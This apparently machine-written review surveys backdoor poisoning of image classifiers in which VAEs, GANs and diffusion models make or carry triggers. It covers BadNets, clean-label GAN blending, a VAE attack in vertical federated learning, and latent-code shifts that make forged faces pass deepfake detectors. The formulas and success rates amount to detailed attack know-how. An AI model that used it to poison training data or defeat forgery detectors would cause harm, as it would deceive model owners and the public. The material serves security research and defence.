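# Backdoor triggers made with variational autoencoders and other generative models

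## Backdoor poisoning and the generative models behind the triggers

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in an input. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "stop sign". Attackers usually use data poisoning, which means altering some of the pictures from which the classifier learns. The classifier trained on the poisoned data is called the victim model.

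Early triggers, such as a bright square in a corner or a sticker, were crude, and anyone who looked through the training data could spot them. By 2019 researchers had begun using generative models to make triggers or the images that carry them. Generative models are networks that produce new images resembling the ones they learned from, and they include the variational autoencoder (VAE), the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model.

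### A patch and a false label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the simplest form of the attack in *BadNets*. They first attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of grayscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in ordinary MNIST images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, and gave the copies a label they chose. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture.

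Gu and colleagues tried the single pixel on all 90 ordered pairs of digits, so that, for instance, the network would classify a 1 with the trigger as a 5. In every pair, the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of the triggered images, while its error on untouched images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels. In a poisoned image, the lit pixel matches the label but the digit's shape does not, so the network learns to rely on the pixel. They found filters in the network's first layer that appeared to detect only the trigger.

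Owners usually test a new classifier on images held back from training. Those images don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored classifier passes the test.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. When one of them was placed on stop signs, the victim model classified more than 90% of the signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

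### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe a result of this kind. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the victim model assigns to the attacker's target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

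where $f$ is the victim model, $T$ is the function that applies the trigger, and $y$ is the true class of the image $x$.

For example, a test set might have 10,000 images in ten equal classes. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on the 9,000 images outside the target class, because a sound classifier would assign the other 1,000 to that class anyway. If the victim model assigns 8,550 of the 9,000 to the target class after the trigger is applied, the ASR is 8,550/9,000, or 95%. If the target-class images were included, even an attack that had no effect would score about 10%.

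Even without a backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) can be above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that a model trained on entirely clean labels classifies 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat" through ordinary confusion. An ASR of 10% would therefore be 9.9 percentage points above the clean model's rate for truck-to-deer, but only 3.9 points above it for dog-to-cat.

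Clean accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attack with a high ASR still fails if clean accuracy collapses, because the owner would discard the model. In practice, clean accuracy usually drops only slightly. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) repeated plain backdoor poisoning on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with several kinds of classifier. ASR ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

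Average accuracy can hide damage to one class. In the traffic-sign experiment, the bomb sticker lowered average clean accuracy from 90.0% to 87.1%, which an owner might accept, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. For this reason, *Narcissus* (2022), which presents a clean-label attack, a type described below, argues for reporting accuracy on clean target-class images separately.

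The poison rate is the share of training data the attacker has altered, but papers calculate it in two ways. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide the number of altered samples by the size of the whole training set, while Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, divide by the number of training images in the target class. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker alters 500 images, all in the target class. The poison rate is 1% by the first method and 10% by the second.

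### Labels and access

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples as well as the images. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks it, and simple software can flag it too. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, some of them plainly mislabelled.

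In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct to a person. Simply adding the patch to images that already belong to the target class is rarely effective. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class, even with a quarter of that class poisoned. The model can learn the label "bird" from the bird in the picture, so it doesn't need the patch. The attacker has to make the bird harder to recognise or the trigger more useful, and generative models can help with both.

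The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks is less clear when people cannot judge the label by eye. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors of forged faces by adding computer-generated faces labelled as real to the training data. The false labels make this a dirty-label attack, but an inspector who mistakes a generated face for a photograph cannot tell that its label is false.

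The attacker's access matters at least as much as what happens to the labels. Abad and colleagues explain that backdoors can enter through the data, malicious code, or direct changes to a model's weights. Gu and colleagues assumed a great deal of access. Their attacker is the company the user hires to train the model, which can change the data, the training settings or the finished weights. The attacker may also publish a pretrained model for others to adapt. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. It scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network trained without the backdoor and adapted in the same way scored 70.2% on the triggered images, which suggests that the backdoor partly survived the retraining.

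Attackers who only supply data have fewer options. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes their attack in four steps: the attacker selects samples, the attacker inserts the trigger, the user trains the model without the attacker's control, and the attacker presents a triggered input. In the typical setting, described in *Narcissus*, the victim gathers a dataset from many sources, one of which is hostile.

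Such an attacker often trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim model and tunes the trigger on it. The more closely the surrogate resembles the victim, the more the attack assumes about the victim. Xiang and colleagues give both models the same architecture, reasoning that modern vision systems share similar backbones. Han and colleagues give the surrogate a different architecture and train it on data that do not overlap with the victim's, which is a harder test of whether the trigger transfers to the victim model.

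### Autoencoders, GANs and latent diffusion

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the decoder's output. Because the code is much smaller than the image, training favors keeping the information most useful for reconstruction.

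A plain autoencoder is a poor source of new images. Nothing in its training governs the codes that lie between those of real pictures, and decoding one of them may give a smear. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, dealt with this by having the encoder produce a small cloud of codes for each image. Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in the code (the square of $\sigma$ is the variance). The model then draws a code from that cloud,

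$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. The decoder rebuilds the image from $z$. Keeping the randomness in $\epsilon$ lets the training signal pass through the draw to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so encoder and decoder can learn together.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

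Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the cloud the encoder assigns to image $x$, $p(x \mid z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images given a code, and $p(z)$ is a fixed reference, normally the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the cloud lies from the reference. For bell curves it has a closed form,

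$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right),$$

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Moving one mean out to 2 costs 2 units. Shrinking one standard deviation to 0.1, so that the cloud is nearly a point, costs about 1.8.

Reconstruction alone favours tight, widely separated clouds, while the KL term pulls them toward a common centre, where they overlap. An attacker can use this overlap because small changes to the code tend to produce small, plausible changes in the picture. With some extra constraints during training, single numbers in the code can come to control single features. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation*, trained a VAE variant in which separate codes controlled features such as the thickness of a handwritten digit or the expression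 on a face. They used it for defence, to check whether a classifier's answer stays stable under harmless changes.

GANs reach realistic images by another road. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

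"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each must improve as the other does. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half of being real.

The original GAN has no encoder, so to edit an existing photograph, Turner and colleagues had to search for the code $z$ whose image $G(z)$ came closest to it. The match was never exact. A VAE's encoder computes the code in one pass, but VAE images have historically been less realistic than GAN images.

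Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds known amounts of noise to an image and teaches a network to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This takes a lot of computation on full-size images, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran diffusion in the compressed space of an autoencoder. An encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers $z_0$, the diffusion model learns to denoise such grids, and a decoder turns the denoised grid into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. One of the two autoencoders they tried uses a slight KL penalty, as in a VAE.

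Stable Diffusion, the image generator used in several of the attacks, works this way. Editing an image uses both the VAE's encoder and its decoder, while generating one from noise uses only the decoder. The VAE therefore remains relevant, although other models have long produced better samples. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach for diffusion-based models, though designs now differ widely and some systems don't use a VAE. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the VAE encoder with a frozen network that already recognises image content, and trains only a new decoder.

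### Two things called "latent"

Papers on backdoors use "latent space" for two unrelated things. One is the generator's latent space, the set of all codes from which a generative model can produce an image. The other is the victim's feature space, the victim model's internal representation of inputs, usually taken from its last hidden layer.

The word "latent" has different meanings in paper titles. In *Latent Space-Based Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Kristanto, Wang and Rudolph, 2022), it refers to the generator's latent space. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), it refers to the victim model's. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a defence paper, also uses it for the victim model, and defines the latent representation as the layer just before the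 final linear one. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses "latent backdoor" in the everyday sense, for a backdoor that lies dormant in a published model until somebody adapts that model to a new task.

An attacker with a generator can change codes in its latent space without interacting with the victim model. The effect on the victim's feature space is indirect. It depends on what the decoder produces from the new code and what the victim model learned from the resulting images, so a small change in one space can correspond to a large change in the other.

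### What the generative model does in an attack

In the simplest arrangement, the generative model makes only the image, and the trigger is added separately. Turner and colleagues use a GAN's latent space to blend a target-class image part of the way toward another class, which makes it harder to classify, and then add an ordinary corner patch as the trigger. At test time, the attacker needs only the patch.

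The trigger can also be a change to the latent code. Han and colleagues add a fixed shift $t$ to a code $w$ and use the image $G(w + t)$. The poisoned images share a direction in the generator's latent space, which may show up as a rougher skin texture, rather than a common patch of pixels. The attacker needs the generator at test time as well, to produce triggered images.

Other attacks train a network to generate a sample-specific trigger, a pattern tailored to each input. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites as an example the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, which also penalises patterns that would work on other images. These networks are often encoder-decoders structured like an autoencoder, but without the VAE's sampling step or KL term.

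A generative model can also find or add an ordinary visible feature, such as a broad smile, to serve as the trigger. Han and colleagues also use a version of this method, so their paper covers two roles.

Finally, synthetic training data can carry the poison. People with few real images now enlarge their datasets with generated ones, and Xiang and colleagues insert a latent change into Stable Diffusion so that some of the generated target-class images are already poisoned. Here the victim gets training data from the generative model, whereas in the other roles the victim need not know that the model exists.

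Attacks meant only to corrupt a generator's own output are a different problem. Examples include the attacks on autoencoders and GANs in *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) and the poisoned text encoders in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026).

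## Experiments with generated images that carry a separate trigger

In the simplest arrangement, a generative model prepares the poisoned images and the trigger is an ordinary patch. Two studies test this in detail. Turner and colleagues used a GAN to make training images harder to classify. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a VAE to replace the images in a system where several parties train one model together. Both attacks are clean-label and appear to work because the generated images give the victim model less useful information apart from the patch.

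### Why a patch on a correctly labelled image fails

Turner and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of 5,000. They first repeated the dirty-label attack from *BadNets*, and 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the whole set, were enough to plant a backdoor. They then put the same patch only on images that already belonged to the target class. With fewer than 300 poisoned images, this had almost no effect, and even 1,250, a quarter of the class, were enough for only one target class. An attacker can make up for this by poisoning more images, but the number needed is large. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), describes an earlier clean-label attack that needed more than 40% of the target class.

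The explanation lies in how training adjusts the model's weights. At each step, the training program computes a loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the label, and changes the weights to lower it. For each image, the usual loss for classifiers is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. Lowering this loss pushes up the score for that class with a strength of $1 - p$. If the model gives the correct class, "bird", a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02. If it gives "bird" a probability of only 0.10, the push is 0.90, which is 45 times as strong.

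A clear photograph of a bird with a patch in the corner soon falls into the first group, because the model learns what birds look like from thousands of bird photographs without the patch. After that, the patched image has little influence on the weights, and the link between the patch and the label stays weak.

Dirty-label attacks don't have this problem, because nothing in the picture supports its false label. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) gives this as the reason dirty-label attacks are stronger. A clean-label attacker wants the same effect from pictures that a person would still call birds.

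### Blending an image toward another class

Turner and colleagues looked for such pictures in the latent space of a GAN. They took an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from some other class, and searched for the latent code that reproduces each of them best:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z} \|x_i - G(z)\|_2 .$$

Here $G$ is the generator, and the double bars measure the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. To get closer matches they trained each GAN on only the two classes they wanted to blend, although a single GAN gave similar results. They then mixed the two codes and decoded the mixture:

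$$x = G(\tau z_1 + (1 - \tau) z_2).$$

Finally, they added the patch to $x$ and gave it the label of $x_1$. Mixing the codes of a frog and a horse produces a frog whose shape and colours drift toward those of a horse, whereas mixing their pixels would produce a double exposure.

The formula and the figure that illustrates it define $\tau$ in opposite ways. In the formula, $\tau = 1$ gives back the target-class image, but in the figure's caption, $\tau = 0$ is the original frog and $\tau = 1$ is the horse. The experiments follow the caption, so the setting that Turner and colleagues preferred, $\tau = 0.2$, means 80% of the target-class code and 20% of the other. Putting 0.2 into the printed formula would produce an image mostly of the wrong class, and the attack would no longer be clean-label. From here on, $\tau$ means the share of the other class.

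An earlier version of the work, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, describes in words several results that the later version shows only as curves. With "deer" as the target class, values of $\tau$ below 0.2 did about as well as the patch alone. At 0.2 and 0.3, the attack did much better when it had 300 images, or 6% of the class. The lower values included $\tau = 0$, where the GAN redraws the picture imperfectly but doesn't move it toward another class. This suggests that the gain at higher values comes from the movement rather than the redrawing, at least for deer.

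Images usually stayed plausible up to $\tau = 0.2$, and the attack began to work at that value, so 0.2 was the only one of the four values tested that met both conditions.

Across all ten target classes, the GAN attack usually beat the patch alone, most clearly with 75 or 300 poisoned images. Many of the GAN images were heavily distorted, but Turner and colleagues found no clearly mislabelled ones among those they inspected. They argue that ordinary datasets contain so many poor-quality images that a few more would not attract attention. They inspected the images themselves, knowing what to look for, and did not ask outside viewers.

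Clean accuracy did not visibly change except when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The victim model then had no training examples of that class without the patch, so it learned to identify the class by the patch and failed to recognise it when the patch was absent. Overall accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points, the full share of one class in ten.

*HaS-Nets* (2020), which presents a defence, includes a separate test of the GAN attack. With 25% of the target class poisoned and no effective defence in place, the ASR was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST. The attack can therefore work well when other researchers run it if the attacker controls enough of the class, though *HaS-Nets* rates it as weaker than conventional attacks that change the labels.

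### A method without a generative model did better

Turner and colleagues also made images hard to classify in a second way, with no GAN. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a classifier wrong. They took a surrogate model with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and looked for the altered image that this model found hardest to label correctly:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

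The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the new image $x'$ close to the original $x$, $y$ is the true label, and $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's weights. The main setting was $\varepsilon = 300$ in Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, so this allows a typical change of about 5 units in each value.

The perturbation attack worked better than the GAN attack. With only 75 poisoned images, it achieved an ASR above 50% for half of the target classes. The GAN attack also improved on the patch alone, but by less, and the gap between the two methods widened as Turner and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images.

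Turner and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two methods make images hard to classify in different ways. Blended images tend to be blurry, with no strong features of any class, while perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, some of them too faint for a person to see.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier adds up points for each class. A blurry image of a bird might give two points to "bird" and two to "dog", so a patch worth one extra point for "bird" is enough to get the training label right. That patch is far too weak to change the trained model's answer on a sharp photograph of a dog, which gives eight points to "dog". A perturbed image of a bird might also give eight points to "dog" during training. To label that image correctly, the model has to make the patch worth more than eight points, which is also enough to change its answer on the photograph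 of the dog.

Turner and colleagues tested this idea by adding random noise to training images of dogs before applying the patch. A little noise strengthened the attack, but enough noise to wipe out the picture's content ruined it. This fits their explanation, because a model can use the patch to label an image with no content while giving the patch very little weight. The evidence is indirect, though, because noise and GAN blur damage images in different ways.

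They also tracked the loss on 300 perturbed images of cars throughout training. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the patch from the same images, the loss stayed high until the end of training. The victim model had trained on these images repeatedly without learning to recognise the cars in them. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern for the other nine classes. This is the paper's most direct evidence that hard images make a trigger easier to learn, but it comes from the perturbation attack, and they did not report the same measurement for the GAN images.

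Turner and colleagues also tested blending the pixels of two images directly, with no generative model. This beat the patch alone but fell short of the GAN attack, so the GAN helped somewhat. An attacker who can train a surrogate classifier can do better by using perturbations computed from it. The surrogate doesn't have to resemble the victim closely. Perturbations from a surrogate with a different architecture, trained on a different dataset, were weaker but still clearly beat the patch alone. The GAN attack's remaining advantage is that it doesn't need a classifier.

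The patch was a black-and-white square, three pixels on each side, and easy to see. Turner and colleagues made a fainter version by raising or lowering the existing pixel values by as little as 16 units out of 255. With the perturbation method and "dog" as the target, the faint patch failed with 75 images and worked with 300. An attacker can also train with the faint patch and switch to the full-strength one at test time. This raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch had an ASR above 20%, and it also greatly improved the GAN attack.

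Random flips and crops, a routine form of data augmentation, made a patch in one corner almost useless because cropping often removed it. Copying the patch into all four corners solved the problem. In tests on the "frog" class with the perturbation method, augmentation even increased the ASR of the four-corner patch. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmentation makes the task harder, so the classifier relies more on the patch.

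### Finding difficult images, or generating them from nothing

If difficulty is what matters, an attacker could simply pick images that are already difficult. According to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Gao and colleagues did this in 2023 with three measures of difficulty: the loss on an image, the size of the gradient it produces, and how often the model goes from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it during training. *Wicked Oddities* ranks target-class images by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For an image whose true class is the first of two, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.14 away from the correct (1, 0), and a prediction of (0.2, 0.8) is 1.13 away. Patching the images with the largest distances gave a higher ASR.

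These results give a different kind of support to Turner and colleagues' account, because the only change to the pictures was the added trigger. They also reduce the need for a generative model, since otherwise unaltered photographs have no blur or distortion to explain.

Blending and perturbing are both weak when the attacker can place only a few images. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, tested the attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 0.85% with 25 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set) and 0.98% with 50 (0.1%).

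Their own attack reached 35.28% and 47.71% with the same numbers of images. A diffusion model generates the images from scratch, and the patch never appears in the training data. Souri and colleagues adjust each poisoned image until it would change a surrogate model's weights in nearly the same direction as a patched image with the target label, so training on the poisoned images has roughly the same effect as training on patched ones.

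The diffusion model supplies good starting images. As it removes noise, a weak signal steers it toward images whose gradients already point roughly in the direction the attack needs, and a stronger signal keeps them recognisable as members of their class. An older attack called Sleeper Agent also matches gradient directions but starts from real photographs, chosen for their large gradients. It reached 13.44% and 29.11%, so the generated images account for much of the gain. Souri and colleagues saw a similar gain when they gave their images to a third attack, whose ASR rose from 1.54% to 17.58%.

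All of those figures are for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. On three other architectures, the new attack averaged 21.38% with 50 images. The attack also needs a diffusion model trained on all or most of the victim's dataset, which few outsiders would have.

### A VAE in vertical federated learning

Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their raw data. In vertical federated learning, each party, called a client, holds different features of the same samples, such as one piece of every image. A central server holds the labels. Each client runs a small network that turns its features into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends this to the server. The server joins the embeddings, predicts the class, and returns gradients that each client uses to adjust its network.

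A hostile client in such a system doesn't have the labels, so it can't change them. Its attack has to be clean-label, and it must first work out which samples belong to the target class. Earlier attacks got this information from the server's gradients. Lee and colleagues don't use the gradients, so their attack is also harder to block by adding noise to the gradients. They assume that several clients collude and already know a few labels. On CIFAR-10, the colluding clients knew 350 labels, about 50 of them from the target class.

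The VAE has two jobs. It begins by helping to find the target-class samples. The colluding clients exchange their pieces of each picture, and each trains a VAE on what it has collected. To the usual VAE loss, Lee and colleagues add a triplet loss, computed on the mean vector $\mu$ that the encoder produces for a sample:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(a, p, n) = \max\left(\|\mu(a) - \mu(p)\|^2 - \|\mu(a) - \mu(n)\|^2 + \kappa,\; 0\right).$$

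Here $a$ and $p$ are two samples known to belong to the target class, $n$ is a sample from another class, and $\kappa$ is a margin. If $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the squared distance from $a$ to $p$ is 0.5, the loss is zero only when the squared distance from $a$ to $n$ is at least 0.7. Training on many triplets clusters the target class in the VAE's latent space and pushes the other classes away.

A small classifier then uses the mean vectors to predict the class of every unlabelled sample. Each attacker keeps only the samples that its classifier assigns to the target class with very high confidence, above 99.8% in all the experiments. The attackers compare lists and accept the samples that a majority chose.

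The VAE also generates the replacement images. Before the vote, each attacker retrains its VAE on its own piece of the samples that its classifier selected. During joint training, the attacker draws a random code $z$ from a standard normal distribution, decodes it, replaces its real piece of a poisoned sample with the result, and adds its part of the patch. The honest clients still send embeddings of the real image, so each poisoned sample combines real and generated content.

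The patch was a bright rectangle with a dark cross. Lee and colleagues intensified it by multiplying its background by 20 to 95, depending on the dataset, and a stronger patch gave a higher ASR. They limited the patch's area but did not test whether a person could see it. Visibility matters less than usual in this system because the server receives only embeddings of the pictures.

### What the VAE contributed to the attack

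In most experiments, Lee and colleagues used ten clients, five of them hostile. They tested five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. They poisoned 1% of the whole training set, or 0.5% for the 20-class data. If all classes in a dataset are the same size, both rates equal 10% of the target class, which is between the 6% and 25% settings used by Turner and colleagues.

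The attack reached an ASR of 94.89% on MNIST, 88.23% on Fashion-MNIST and 93.95% on CIFAR-10. The better of two earlier attacks, BadVFL and VILLAIN, reached 53.29%, 63.40% and 67.10%. The comparison is not entirely even, because the earlier attacks were designed for a single attacker and Lee and colleagues had to extend them to five. BadVFL also depended heavily on which labelled sample it started from, and its results varied widely between runs.

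The tests that remove one part of the attack at a time are more informative. The table gives the averages when the attackers kept the original images and when they replaced them with VAE images, using the same patch in both cases.

| Dataset | ASR, VAE images | ASR, original images | Clean accuracy, VAE images | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.35% | 32.97% | 97.94% | 97.84% |
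| Fashion-MNIST | 82.44% | 46.46% | 88.39% | 86.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.65% | 12.13% | 58.59% | 58.99% |
| SVHN | 91.97% | 40.58% | 70.23% | 71.24% |

On CIFAR-10, the replacement turned a failed attack into an almost completely successful one. Even the 12.13% figure overstates the patch's effect on real images, because a classifier that is wrong 41% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over nine classes, would put between 4% and 5% of other images into the target class without any trigger.

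Lee and colleagues give much the same explanation as Turner and colleagues. They argue that the server's model relies on the patch because the patch is always the same, while the decoded images vary and are harder to identify. They did not measure this reliance directly, for instance by removing the patch and tracking the loss, or compare the VAE images with cruder replacements such as blurred pictures or noise. The experiment shows that replacing the images has a large effect, but not whether the replacements have to come from a VAE.

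Turner and colleagues attributed the modest ASR of their blended GAN images to blur, yet images decoded from random VAE codes, which also tend to be blurry, gave an ASR above 90% on three datasets. The intense patch may explain part of the difference, as may the real pieces from honest clients, which keep some strong features in every poisoned sample. Neither study tested these explanations.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 58%, with or without the attack, while Turner and colleagues had classifiers with 87% to 92%. A weak classifier is poor at using ordinary features, so a patch might override them more easily. Two other results suggest that this isn't the main reason the attack worked. The VAE images also nearly tripled the ASR on MNIST, where the model was almost 98% accurate. On SVHN, Lee and colleagues varied the size of the embeddings. Clean accuracy rose from 45.02% at the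 smallest size to 71.57% at the largest, while the ASR was 94.07% and 93.29% at those two sizes and dipped to about 87% in between. Still, nobody has shown that the attack works on a CIFAR-10 classifier of ordinary accuracy.

The triplet loss helped most on CIFAR-10, whose images are harder, raising the ASR from 76.18% to 92.72%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the gains were about 5 and 3 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. The vote mattered more. When each hostile client placed its own small patch and used its own list of samples, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.79% to 34.45%. The clients then often poisoned different samples, so many samples carried only part of the trigger and kept more of their real content.

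### How far the attack disturbs training

Lee and colleagues also analysed how the attack affects training. Training is meant to reach a stationary point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss $F$ is zero and small adjustments bring no improvement. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how far from such a point an attacked system can end up.

It rests on three assumptions. The loss must be smooth, with a constant $L$ that limits how quickly its gradient changes. The gradients computed on small batches of data must be right on average, with variance at most $\Gamma$. Finally, the attack must change the gradient of each party by a limited amount, with an expected squared difference of at most $\delta(\rho)$. The number $\rho$ measures how well connected the attackers are to one another. If the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/(4L)$, one step of training satisfies

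$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta_{t+1})\right] \le F(\theta_t) - \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}K\delta(\rho) + \eta^2 K L\left(\Gamma + \delta(\rho)\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of parties, including the server. The second term on the right is the progress made in the step. The third is the loss of progress caused by the attack, and the fourth comes from noise and finite step size. Adding up all the steps and dividing by the sum of the learning rates gives a bound on the smallest squared gradient reached in training. If the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, everything in that bound fades away except

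$$2K\delta(\rho).$$

This remainder is the stationarity gap. With ten clients and a server, $K$ is 11, so the gap is 22 times $\delta(\rho)$. Without an attack, $\delta(\rho)$ is zero and the bound matches the known bound for ordinary vertical federated learning.

The gap is an upper limit, so training may end closer to a stationary point. The theorem doesn't cover the attack success rate. In the experiments, the disturbance barely reduced clean accuracy.

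Lee and colleagues argued for the link between $\delta$ and $\rho$ informally rather than deriving it. They reasoned that better-connected attackers see more of each picture, so they identify and poison more target-class samples. They tested this with 20 clients, ten of them attackers, starting with the attackers in a chain and adding connections until all ten were directly linked to each other. The change in the server's gradients grew with the first few connections and soon levelled off, partly because the poison rate was capped. On MNIST and SVHN, the most sparsely connected attackers could not agree on any target-class samples, so they poisoned nothing.

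## Experiments in which the trigger is a shift in the latent code

When the trigger is a shift in the latent code, it changes different pixels in every image, because its effect depends on what the image shows. In a face, it might widen the mouth, wherever the mouth is. The victim model therefore has to learn a feature instead of a fixed pattern of pixels.

### An early attempt with unconvincing images

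Kristanto, Wang and Rudolph tried using a shift in the latent code as the trigger in 2022. Han and colleagues, who later built a similar attack, report that Kristanto and colleagues found the trigger by optimisation and assumed the attacker had access to the victim model. Few outsiders have such access, and the attacker also needed ordinary images to poison.

Kristanto and colleagues admitted that their poisoned images barely resembled the original class. Han and colleagues suggest that the causes were the way the attack interpolated between codes and the generator's highly entangled latent space, in which one direction changes several features at once. A shift meant to change an object's colour may therefore also change its shape. Han and colleagues did not run this attack in their own experiments, so their figures don't show how much they improved on its success rate.

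### Making forged faces pass as real

Han and colleagues knew of only one earlier backdoor attack on detectors of forged faces. Its trigger was a chessboard sticker in the corner of the picture. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) later presented a network that generates invisible triggers for deepfake detectors.

In the attack by Han and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture and can't see its training data, but can add images to that data. Most of the experiments used StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic faces. It first converts random numbers into an intermediate code $w$, and then its generator $G$ makes a face from that code. The attacker picks random codes, adds the same shift $t$ to each, and labels the resulting faces "real". Because the codes are random, the attacker doesn't need photographs to make the poisoned images.

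Han and colleagues found the shift in two ways. The optimised trigger comes from a surrogate model $M$, a detector that the attacker trains. The attacker looks for the shift that makes the surrogate most inclined to call generated faces real:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M(G(w + t)),\, \text{real}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, and the average runs over random codes, so a single $t$ has to work for many different faces. This search puts no limit on the length of $t$, and a long shift could ruin the picture. Han and colleagues therefore rescale it to a chosen length $\alpha$:

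$$t \leftarrow \alpha \, \frac{t}{\|t\|_2}.$$

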